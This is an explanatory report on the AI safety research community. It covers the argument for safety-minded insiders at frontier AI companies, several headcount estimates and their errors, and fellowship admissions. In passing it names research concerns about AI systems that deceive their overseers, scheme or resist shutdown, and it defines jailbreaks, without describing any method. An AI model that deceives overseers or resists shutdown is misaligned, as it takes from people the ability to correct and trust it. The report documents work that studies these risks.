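# The small size of the AI safety research community and the case for influential insiders in industry

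## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety research is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. Technical researchers try to make AI models do what their users intend (alignment), study the computations inside them (interpretability) and test them for dangerous abilities. Non-technical safety work covers policy, governance and advocacy. People in the field disagree about whether to include the engineers who guard a company's models against theft or the staff who stop customers from misusing them. Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms that AI already does, such as biased hiring software and mass surveillance, are mostly a separate community. WVIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the factions, lists them separately from the "safetyists", who mainly fear a catastrophe.

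Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose models. They train a model on vast amounts of data, adjust its behaviour with further training, test it and sell access to it. The 2024 revision of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders, with Mistral and xAI as contenders. There are few such companies because frontier models are expensive to build. By 2025, one took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a Transformer article on how safety researchers separated from universities.

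Capabilities work is work that mainly makes AI systems more powerful, through bigger training runs, better model designs or better data. Most jobs at a frontier company feed into it, even those in sales and fundraising, because they help the company grow. Capabilities work is hard to separate from safety work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people preferred. Most researchers class this as an alignment technique because it makes models easier to control, but it also made them more useful, and 80,000 Hours thinks it arguably sped up the whole field. Writing in 2022 on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considered whether safety and capabilities go together like building aeroplanes and keeping them from crashing, or whether a community that holds both is as odd as one in which Exxon and Greenpeace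 attend the same parties. Readers who find the aeroplane comparison more apt will probably be more open to the case for insiders than those who favour the Exxon one.

In this debate, an insider is an employee, executive or board member of a frontier AI company who wants its risks reduced. An outsider works on AI safety at a nonprofit, university, government body or other organisation that does not build frontier models. People who measure the field count in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount of work split among part-time workers. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated the whole field at about 1,100 FTEs.

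Neglectedness is how little work a problem receives relative to its importance. It matters for career choice because the tenth person to work on a problem usually adds more than the ten-thousandth, who arrives after the best opportunities have been taken. In *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner (2023) compared 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people doing capabilities research in machine learning. On those figures, one more person would increase the number of alignment researchers by about 0.3% and the number of capabilities researchers by 0.001%. Headcount is a rough guide to results, because some researchers achieve many times what others do and AI systems now do part of the work in both fields.

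### The premises

The case for influential insiders joins a claim about numbers to a claim about how companies make up their minds. Step by step, it runs like this:

1. Few people work on AI safety, given the size of the problem.
2. A few companies make the decisions that matter most for how dangerous AI becomes.
3. Those companies listen more to people who share their wish to build AI than to people who don't.
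4. The harm that such a person prevents outweighs whatever he or she adds to the speed of development.
5. So a few people who want AI to progress and also want its harms reduced matter, in the right posts, out of proportion to their number.

The size of the field can be counted, but the count depends on who is included. A small field is not by itself a reason to work at a company, since nonprofits and governments are short of the same people. That reason has to come from the argument's steps about companies. Other writers draw different conclusions from the shortage. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, for instance, cites a ratio of about 3.6 researchers to every advocate in American AI safety as a sign that the field needs more advocates.

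The claim that the decisions of frontier AI companies matter most is a judgment about power, though the companies are easy to count. Their executives choose how fast to scale up, which tests a model must pass, when to release it and how much computing to give to safety research. But they make these choices under competition, and 80,000 Hours expects this commercial pressure to make the companies behave more alike. The stronger the pressure, the less freedom a chief executive has to act on advice, so the less a person gains by being able to give it.

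The weakest-supported part of the argument concerns whom companies listen to, which is a question of organisational behaviour. It contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that staff have more sway than outsiders. A venture capitalist argued this in early 2025 in Brookings' *Researchers United?*, citing a conversation with an AI technologist. The technologist had said that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, that standout researchers earned $5 million a year or more, and that a company that lost them could not quickly hire replacements. This scarcity gives such people bargaining power. The commentary also concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that the leaders control the budgets.

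The other claim is that companies give more weight to staff who want AI to progress. The evidence for this is thin. 80,000 Hours advises that criticism carries far more force from a high performer, but a high performer may still wish that nobody did the work. Staff comments under *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a post urging safety researchers to call openly for a halt, are more relevant. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind expected that publicly calling for a ban would annoy colleagues and reduce influence inside the company, but thought that arguing the same case in internal channels would be much less risky. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic reported regularly voicing such views at work with few social consequences, but doubted that this would hold elsewhere. These are two people's impressions of their own workplaces, but if they are right, companies object more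 to public embarrassment than to disagreement, which is a weaker claim than the original one.

80,000 Hours warns that companies tend to hire people who believe in what they are doing. Colleagues can also change a newcomer's mind through social pressure as well as good reasons. An employee may get managers to listen by coming to agree with them, and then have few differing views to offer.

Weighing prevented harm against added speed requires estimating how much one person's work hastens dangerous systems and judging how much risk anyone may add in order to remove more. 80,000 Hours proposes a rule of thumb against work whose main effect is to speed up progress, but allows exceptions. It notes that some people would allow none as long as nobody has a plan for making AI safe. Others give the added speed less weight because of replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same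 work if they turned the job down. 80,000 Hours finds this unconvincing because whoever gets the offer is probably better at the job than the runner-up.

Another reason to tolerate some acceleration is that careful companies might need to stay ahead of careless ones. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked whether readers would rather OpenAI reached superintelligence (AI far more able than any human) in 2040 or Facebook did in 2044. He made up the dates and admitted that 2030 and 2060 might be more accurate. In that case, the extra thirty years could transform alignment research. The answer therefore depends on how long the delay would be and on whether the leading company really is the careful one, which an insider has an obvious motive to believe.

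### Three kinds of insider

Insiders hold very different posts, and their influence comes from different places.

A safety researcher's job is to reduce risk, and they affect the company mainly through that work. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained that he was moving from a large funder of safety research to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how the company's model, Claude, should behave, and to see frontier development at first hand. He thinks he is more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagined a harder position, in a company that only claims to take the danger seriously, where ten worried employees can carry out safety measures that need few resources and don't get in their colleagues' way. He thought they could still cut the risk substantially.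 Several people who commented on the essay doubted that the employees would be free to do even that. A similar doubt appears in an older forum exchange, *Getting more value-aligned people in the AIS community onto the safety teams*, where one participant observed that the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI already consisted almost entirely of people who shared the community's values but lacked influence.

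The argument best fits capabilities researchers who worry about risk, because they have the scarce skills and want to build AI, or are at least willing to. One example is an Anthropic researcher who commented on *Safety researchers should take public stance*. This person thinks a worldwide moratorium of a few decades would be better than the present course and regards speeding up AI as a downside of the job, but stays because it seems good for Anthropic in particular to have more influence. An OpenAI employee in the same discussion feels good about accelerating capabilities. This person thinks dangerous superintelligence is probably the number one threat to humanity, but that the chance of it killing or disempowering everyone in the next few decades is tiny. If their managers asked whether to slow down, the two would probably give opposite answers, so it is not enough to know that a company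 employs capabilities researchers who worry about risk.

Executives and board members have authority over budgets and releases. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that year that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. According to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (2026), he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the July 2026 staff letter asking the US government to support means of pacing AI development. Even formal authority has limits. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, but employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and he then replaced the board. The technical staff used the bargaining power that the Brookings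 commentary describes in support of Altman.

### How the field moved into industry

The field developed outside the universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and his writings drew in many of today's researchers. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of a machine that pursues paperclips at everyone's expense in a 2003 paper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre at Berkeley in 2016. But as Transformer recounts, most academics dismissed the subject as fringe until recently. The same small community helped start the companies it now worries about. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his 2007 doctoral thesis on superintelligence, and Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. In 2021 seven OpenAI employees left, partly over safety, and started Anthropic,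 which raised $580 million. According to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, most of that money came from rationalists and from effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with limited resources.

Safety researchers joined AI companies for money and access to models. DeepMind offered them time and resources that universities could not match, and as language models grew, outsiders had less access to the systems worth studying. From about 2022, as the companies raced to sell products, they tightened control over what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that lawyers and communications staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. Some researchers chose nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which rely heavily on donors with ties to effective altruism. But the companies have also attracted funders. Holden Karnofsky,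 who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's best-known funder, has joined Anthropic, and in an interview with Wiblin he described ways of having an impact that only a frontier company offers. Carlsmith acknowledged the worry that Anthropic already absorbs too much of the field's talent, but joined anyway. Some of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* counted support for the leading companies, and the resulting race, among the movement's mistakes.

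### Rival responses

Other people accept that the field is small but reject influential insiders as the remedy. Some advise staying out of the companies. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on whether to join a frontier company, expects that one extra researcher there would not substantially change the odds, and *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that safety teams give the companies a good reputation they have not earned. Others want to build broader public support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the leverage over large companies, and that the movement's habit of working in private has left it without allies.

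A third group wants to slow or stop AI development. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* considered this option in reply to Alexander, and Senator Bernie Sanders has called for an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Carlsmith calls the general approach "capability restraint" and argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that it is important. He thinks restraint can also come from inside companies, which can share evidence of danger and support regulation, and he counts both as reasons why someone who wants restraint might still work at one.

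## Counting AI safety researchers

Every count of AI safety researchers is an estimate, because nobody keeps a register of them and the frontier AI companies that employ many of them decline to say how many they have. The estimates differ partly because the field has grown, but mostly because they draw on different sources and include different kinds of work.

Rough early estimates put the number of technical AI safety researchers worldwide at about 50 in 2020, under 100 in 2021 and between 100 and 200 in 2022. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. A reader soon noticed that the database behind that figure lacked several well-known researchers and organisations. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised the estimate to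 400 full-time equivalents in January 2023.

### McAleese's list of organisations

McAleese, whose later total of 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) is the best-known figure, first counted the field in 2022. He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) and left out nearer-term problems such as AI bias and the safety of self-driving cars. He listed the organisations doing this work and estimated how many people at each did it full time. He trusted staff web pages most, then what employees told him, then lists of publications, and LinkedIn least. To include people outside these organisations, he looked at who had posted over about six months on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers share technical work, and added about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees. His 2022 total was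 about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

He repeated the exercise in September 2025. This time he searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and visited their websites. He estimated each organisation's FTEs from its staff page, LinkedIn and its published work, and he describes the final numbers as intuitive guesses. His technical list has 70 organisations, of which 68 are still active and have 620 FTEs between them. The UK government's AI Security Institute is the largest with 50, and most of the others have ten or fewer. The non-technical list has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs, and its largest entry is the European AI Office with 50. The rounded totals are 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, or 1,100 altogether.

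McAleese worked out a total for every year since 2010 and fitted a curve to the totals. For technical work, an exponential curve fitted best, with FTEs growing by 21% a year and organisations by 24%. At that rate, the number of technical FTEs doubles about every 3.6 years. If the trend continued from 620, the field would pass 1,000 technical FTEs in early 2028. The non-technical totals fit a straight line well, although growth sped up around 2023.

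The growth rate is less certain than the 2025 total because McAleese had no staff numbers for earlier years and assumed that each organisation had always had its present staff. Google DeepMind therefore enters the data with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. McAleese's data show about 50 researchers in 2015, but a reader who was around then remembered at most 30 worldwide, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. The assumption also leaves out growth within existing organisations, so the total rises only when someone founds a new one. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation grew steadily from almost nothing to its current size, which gave a growth rate of 28% a year. The true rate is probably above 21%. Another reader noticed that safety seemed to be growing more slowly than capabilities work, which he put at 30 to 40% a year. Some of that difference may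 come from the assumption of constant staff.

McAleese also checked his 2022 curve, which had forecast 484 technical FTEs for 2025. He found 620, so the forecast was 22% too low. Most of the error seems to come from the curve's starting point. At 28% annual growth, 484 in 2025 implies only about 230 in 2022, well below the 300 he had estimated. Starting from 300, the same growth rate gives about 630. This is weaker support for the 28% rate than it looks, because he had since changed the list of organisations, and the new list has no equivalent of the 80 people he had counted from the Alignment Forum.

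### What readers corrected

The most important objection came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell opened at Berkeley. He pointed out that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, not everyone working on AI safety. Many academics work on safety, some of them full time, in groups that don't use the label. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a language model researcher who spends half the week on ordinary benchmarks and half on new alignment methods, and who doesn't appear in his tables. In 2024, he had already told Vaipan, who asked on a forum about the size of the field, that academic safety work had probably grown faster than the new organisations, so the real total could be much higher.

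The technical table lists about fifteen university groups, with roughly 130 FTEs in total. Only one is Chinese, a team of ten at Peking University. The same Berkeley researcher said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that openly describe their work as AI safety.

He also said his own centre had about 18 FTEs, not the 10 McAleese had listed. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 in the table. Some entries were too high. The table listed Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 non-technical FTEs, but a researcher there guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work dealt with the governance of very powerful AI. The rest covers a broad range of ethics and humanities. McAleese accepted that he might have counted too large a share of the work at some centres of this kind as AI safety.

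The published table also has two rows for Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research events for newcomers, one with 10 FTEs and the other with 40. When a reader asked whether the larger number included volunteers, McAleese replied that the repetition was a mistake and that he would remove a row, which lowers the technical total by either 10 or 40. Another published version of the analysis gives 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations and 500 non-technical FTEs at 49. The corrections to single entries partly cancel out, and none moves the total far from 1,100.

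McAleese's 2022 data implied that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his 2025 data implied more than 100. A reader suggested that he keeps discovering people who had already been working for years, and that if this continues, the present figure should be 50 to 100% higher, or between 930 and 1,240 technical FTEs in 2025. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, which is consistent with the reader's explanation, but had also begun assuming constant staff numbers, which raises the estimates for early years even if no new researchers are found. The size of any correction is therefore a guess.

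### Safety staff at four companies

Outsiders know least about safety staffing at the companies. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column published in March, Olson (2026) asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate staffing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which had declined to give her any figures. Glass.ai's software crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It identified 373 people working full time on safety, or about 3.4% of an estimated workforce of more than 11,000 at the four companies.

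According to the column, which Mint reprinted in full, Glass.ai counted people who worked on aligning models with human values, keeping systems secure, or preventing chatbots from driving users into psychosis. To be generous to the companies, it also counted people with uninformative titles such as "member of technical staff" if they might work on safety, as well as fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Some of these people are hardly full-time safety staff, so including them raises the count. Olson acknowledged that the search would also have missed some relevant employees, since it could find only those who had left a public trace.

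OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her that the estimates were too low, and again declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that 119, the estimate for its own staff, materially understated the number of people whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI described its teams as large and growing, and Google DeepMind described its team as extensive. xAI did not reply. Anthropic's objection is plausible, because an engineer who builds monitoring into a product may never describe the work as safety on LinkedIn. But if Anthropic can tell that 119 is materially too low, it presumably has some idea of the right number.

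The denominator of the 3.4% figure includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers must be higher.

Safety makes up a much larger share of AI companies' papers (20%) than of their staff (3.4%). *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, splitting credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors. It classed 255 of companies' 1,272 papers as "safety and reliability", compared with 438 of universities' 3,140 (14%). The most likely reason for the gap between papers and staff is that companies can publish safety results freely but have commercial reasons to keep capabilities results to themselves. Also, most of their employees don't write papers.

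Glass.ai's figure of 119 for Anthropic is about three times McAleese's 40. McAleese counted teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability and estimated their size from the company's research agenda and publications, which leaves out anyone whose work doesn't end in a paper. MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that frontier companies treat safety research and its implementation as separate jobs. Researchers test ideas, and engineers build them into the products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies mostly fill the implementation jobs from their existing engineers.

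Glass.ai's wider definition includes many of these people, along with security staff and temporary fellows. Its count was also made six months later, and Anthropic was growing fast. McAleese's table of non-technical organisations has no entry for Anthropic, so the company's policy staff are not counted. The two figures are therefore compatible. The figure of 40 is closer to the number of people at Anthropic who produce new safety research, though it is probably low for 2026. To estimate how many people there have jobs that involve making the company's models safe, 119 is the better starting point.

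The same pattern holds for the other companies. McAleese counts 30 technical people at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, where about 20 had worked on the Superalignment team before the company dissolved it in 2024. Anthropic's 40 bring the total to 85 technical FTEs, and another 20 work on governance at DeepMind and OpenAI. Glass.ai's count of 373 covers only these three companies and xAI.

Neither count includes capabilities researchers who worry about risk, the people to whom the argument for influential insiders applies best. The July 2026 staff letter gives a hint of how many there might be. More than 1,100 researchers at leading companies signed it, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*. That is about three times as many people as Glass.ai could find in safety roles. Signing a letter takes far less commitment than working in safety,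 though, and some signatories will be the same safety staff.

### Papers and authors

Published papers are a public record of who works on AI safety, including researchers whose employers don't call themselves safety organisations. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) analysed 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model sorted the papers by main concern, using their titles and abstracts. A second pass removed papers in which safety was only a minor topic, which left 2,182 of the 3,172 candidates. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

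As a check, Silva had a second language model repeat the sorting on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on whether safety was a real motive of the paper in 85% of cases, though much of that agreement could be due to chance, since most candidates passed the test. Where the models disagreed, human review supported the first one in 29 of 34 cases. The totals are probably right to within some tens of per cent, a small error compared with a 38-fold increase.

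At McAleese's 21% a year, the number of technical FTEs would have grown only 2.6-fold over the same five years. Output per author in computer science as a whole has not risen enough to explain the difference. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that nearly all of the long-run growth in computer science papers came from additional authors rather than higher output per author. From 2022 to 2025, when many scientists began writing with the help of language models, output per author rose modestly, but new authors still supplied most of the new papers. If safety follows the rest of computer science, many more people now write safety papers than in 2020, but few of them need to be full-time safety researchers. Once chatbots became the industry's main product, a researcher who had worked on another aspect of language models could write a paper on jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore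 its rules) and then return to the earlier subject.

Affiliations also suggest that most published safety research now comes from people whom a list of safety organisations would miss. In a separate classification of papers at the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 999 of the papers accepted in 2026, or 8.3%, were safety papers. That count doesn't yet include NeurIPS, which takes place in December. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at these conferences had a verified connection to a known safety organisation, company or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available had one, or 16%. The true share is higher, because the list of organisations is incomplete and the search covered only the first page and the acknowledgements, but it still seems to be a minority.

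Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 for work on safety or ethics, filtering first by keywords and then with a language model. They found 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these authors, 9,634 had written only papers that matched safety keywords and no ethics keywords, but just 1,233 of them had more than one paper in the collection.

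The 1,233 figure is close to McAleese's 1,100 by coincidence. Half of the people McAleese counted work on policy and advocacy and seldom publish at such conferences, while many of the repeat authors are academics he never listed. The 1,233 also excludes 2,328 repeat authors who matched both sets of keywords, and authors with several papers are more likely to have such a mixed record. So between 1,233 and 3,561 people wrote repeatedly on safety in those six years, by a broad definition that includes robustness (whether a system keeps working on unfamiliar inputs) and explaining what models do.

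It is normal for most authors to appear only once. In 2022 McAleese applied Lotka's law, an old regularity in the study of scientific output, to the Alignment Forum. The law holds that the number of people who have published X items is C ÷ Xⁿ, where C is the number who have published exactly one and n is usually about 2. He found that n = 2.3 fitted best, with C = 80 over six months. These values predict about 16 people with two posts and 6 with three, and about 70% of all authors with just one. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 78% of authors in safety and ethics combined have one paper. Counting everyone who has ever published on safety therefore gives a number several times larger than the group that continues to publish on it.

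Counting papers also leaves out some researchers. Silva found only 11 papers in six years that were mainly about evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, but McAleese lists about 100 full-time-equivalent staff at METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which he classes as evaluation organisations. These organisations mostly publish reports on their own websites or give results directly to companies and governments.

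### What counts as safety

Much of the disagreement over numbers comes from disagreement about what counts as AI safety. NDTV Profit describes the field as a coalition of camps whose priorities sometimes clash. Some researchers want to know whether models do what they are supposed to do, and others fear a system that deceives its overseers or resists being shut down. Another camp, which usually calls its subject AI ethics, puts present-day harms first. Its members seldom write papers with the others. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations among repeat authors stayed within safety or within ethics.

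Roytburg and Miller also describe the objections to each programme. Critics of safety research object that it diverts money, talent and attention from harms people already suffer to speculative ones. Critics of ethics research reply that a demand for justice or inclusivity is hard to turn into anything an engineer can build. Roytburg and Miller think the two programmes need each other, because a system that treats people unjustly isn't safe.

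Silva takes the first objection further, arguing that the accepted definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities. Several conference papers have shown that filters meant to make language models less toxic harm speakers of African American English. The papers presented these as findings about ethics, although a safety measure caused the harm. Silva concedes that the split between safety and ethics is partly built in, since the instructions to the language model assigned social bias to ethics in most cases. But those instructions didn't affect the wording of the abstracts, and only three of 254 papers about race described the harm in safety terms.

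Including ethics would make the headcount much larger. In 2025 the ten conferences accepted 1,213 ethics papers and 1,282 safety papers, so a definition that covered both would roughly double the amount of published work. McAleese's non-technical table already includes two organizations that work largely on how AI affects society now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, at 15 FTEs each. He doesn't include the much larger body of academic ethics research.

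A stricter definition of safety research shrinks the field just as much. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training make up 72% of Silva's safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, deal mainly with the subjects most directly related to catastrophic risk: controlling a model that may be hostile, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological weapons. The share of the field working on catastrophic risk is larger than 1.3%, because interpretability could help to expose a deceptive model and many people study it for that reason. But someone who thinks most interpretability research won't help has grounds for calling the field much smaller than its headcount suggests.

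"Safety" also has an older, engineering sense. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, found that publications had increased since 2016 and that a large share concerned safe reinforcement learning, which aims to let a machine such as a robot learn by trial and error without doing damage in the process. Researchers in that tradition may never have thought about superintelligence. Whether they belong in the total depends on whether the count is meant to cover everyone who makes AI systems safer or only those trying to prevent a disaster.

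80,000 Hours, which cares mainly about the second question, recently gave a much higher estimate than McAleese. Its guide *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* says his figure of 1,100 is probably too low, for the same reason the Berkeley researcher gave, and estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from highly general AI. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* repeats the estimate but adds that not all of these people work on AI systems that might seek power for themselves. Neither guide includes a list or a calculation. The estimate is a judgment by people who know the field well and have no reason to exaggerate its size, since they have a stake in it being seen as neglected.

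### The estimates compared

| Estimate | Date | Whom or what it includes | Method | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese: about 400 FTEs (300 technical, 100 non-technical) | 2022 | Work to reduce existential risk from AI | List of organisations, plus individuals found on a research forum | Technical part too low; non-technical part possibly too high |
| McAleese: about 1,100 FTEs (600 technical, 500 non-technical) | September 2025 | Staff of organisations known for AI safety or governance | List of organisations with a guess for each | Too low, despite some inflated entries |
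| Olson, from Glass.ai: 373 people | March 2026 | Safety, security and user protection at four companies | Software search of public profiles and websites | Probably too low, though it includes some temporary and part-time people |
| 80,000 Hours: a few thousand people | After September 2025 | Work on the most important risks from advanced AI | Judgment, starting from McAleese's 1,100 | Unknown, as there is no list to check |
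| Roytburg and Miller: 9,634 authors, 1,233 of them with two or more papers | 2020 to 2025 | Authors whose papers matched only safety keywords | Keywords and a language model | The larger figure is far too high for full-time researchers; both omit people who don't publish |
| Silva: 1,282 papers | 2025 | Papers on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable AI | Language model reading titles and abstracts | Not a headcount; omits reports and blog posts |

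A defensible estimate is that about 1,000 to 3,000 full-time equivalents (FTEs) were working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI in late 2025 and early 2026. The lower end is McAleese's total after the readers' corrections, and it is almost certainly too low. Replacing his 105 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with Glass.ai's 373 people brings the total to about 1,350. That still leaves out most Chinese groups and the academics who don't call their work AI safety. How many FTEs they add is the largest unknown, but thousands of people have published repeatedly on safety, so several hundred is quite plausible and more than a thousand is possible. A total above 3,000 would have to include people who work on safety only occasionally, or much of AI ethics.

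A figure for the end of 2026 would be about a fifth higher if McAleese's growth rate has held, and perhaps higher still if the year's fellowship graduates, who may number over 2,000, have found jobs in the field. Nobody has yet published a full count. Even a field of 3,000 people would be no larger than the Nature Conservancy, the environmental charity that 80,000 Hours uses for comparison, which employs 3,000 to 4,000. The World Health Organisation employs more than 8,000.

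## What limits the field's growth, and what one more person adds

Thousands of people apply to programmes and jobs in the field each year, and most of their applications are rejected. Newcomers usually enter through a fellowship, spending a few weeks or months on a project with an experienced mentor, often with a stipend. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post, arranges the programmes in a grid by the kind of work they lead to and how ready an applicant should be. Hackathons and reading groups, which anyone can join, are at the bottom. Introductory courses, such as those run by the training organisation BlueDot, are the next level up, followed by programmes that offer a first supervised project, and finally the selective full-time fellowships run by MATS, Anthropic and a few others.

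### From application to job

MATS has the best-documented admissions process. An unsigned MATS analysis, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, follows the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, which left 1,991. After a second round of automated scoring, 804 went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors invited 519 of them to an interview or a test and ranked 189. In the end, 126 people received offers, or 5.7% of all applicants.

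Applying takes a lot of time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes a MATS application that took 22 hours, got as far as a work test and ended without an offer. If each of the 519 people who reached that stage in summer 2026 spent as long, they spent about 11,400 hours in total on that round, or nearly six years of full-time work.

Selection is also imprecise. In a companion analysis, MATS (2026) compared applications with the marks that mentors later gave fellows. The applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in marks, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not who did well. This is partly a statistical effect, because only people who got in receive marks, and most of them had good test scores, so their scores differ too little to predict much. The test may still separate competent programmers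 from incompetent ones. Among the strongest few hundred applicants, though, luck probably decides many cases, and some applicants MATS rejects would have done as well as those it accepts.

Rejected applicants seldom learn how close they came. The post on rejections draws on letters from 20 organisations, almost all of which advised applying again. Nearly half recommended BlueDot, which most people who apply for a top fellowship already know. The post raises the concern that good candidates give up at this point, but nobody has measured how many do.

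A spring 2026 review of the field's hiring needs reported that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and projected that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate during the year. These can both be true because people apply to many programmes at once, which makes the field look harder to enter than it is for someone who keeps applying. In a hypothetical case where 6,000 people each apply to the same ten programmes, with 2,000 places in total, the programmes accept 3.3% of the 60,000 applications, but a third of the people get a place.

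It is less clear what happens to fellows afterwards. MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded startups in the field. Its website now puts the first figure at 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. These are MATS's own figures, and it raises money partly on its results. According to an analysis of MATS data, the 123 alumni who volunteered to answer its 2025 survey were disproportionately engaged and successful.

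Some work in AI safety is precarious. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes 36 scholars whom MATS kept on for further research after the main programme. Within five months of finishing, 61% worked full time on safety. But a third of the cohort were doing independent research, 17% had not found a job, and only 6% had joined a technical safety organisation.

The best evidence on fellowships in general comes from *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, for which Clay looked up 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes. He estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, but he judged this quickly, without a fixed definition, and his sample included only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. About 11% went on to another fellowship, so adding up each programme's graduates counts some people twice. In a reply to a reader, he estimated that about 4.5% worked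 at frontier companies outside the safety teams. Nobody knows how many alumni would have entered the field without a fellowship, and programmes that choose people already committed to safety will have high retention whatever they teach.

The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the headcounts. If it held for 2,000 graduates, 1,600 people would enter the field in 2026, more than McAleese's total of 1,100 for everyone already in it. At his growth rate of 21%, the field adds only about 130 technical researchers a year. Some graduates will already be in his count, and others will join university groups that his list leaves out. But the most likely explanation for most of the gap is that graduates of the shorter and less selective programmes find safety jobs much less often than MATS graduates do.

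### Why a small field turns people away

MATS's interviews with people who hire for the field suggest that supervision is the main limit. According to MATS, a senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who can work alone from the start. They trust the word of a colleague who has worked with a candidate far more than credentials or interviews, because they don't have time to correct a hiring mistake. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to check a stranger.

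Fellowships matter so much for hiring because they let employers watch someone work for months. More than 40% of the first cohort of Anthropic's fellows joined the company full time. But some of the managers MATS interviewed thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance.

Other surveys had broadly similar results. The managers interviewed for BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* most wanted people who could lead work independently. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, adds that one to three years of relevant experience plus a course or fellowship could be enough for this outside technical research. The leaders he surveyed had most trouble finding chiefs of staff and people with policy experience.

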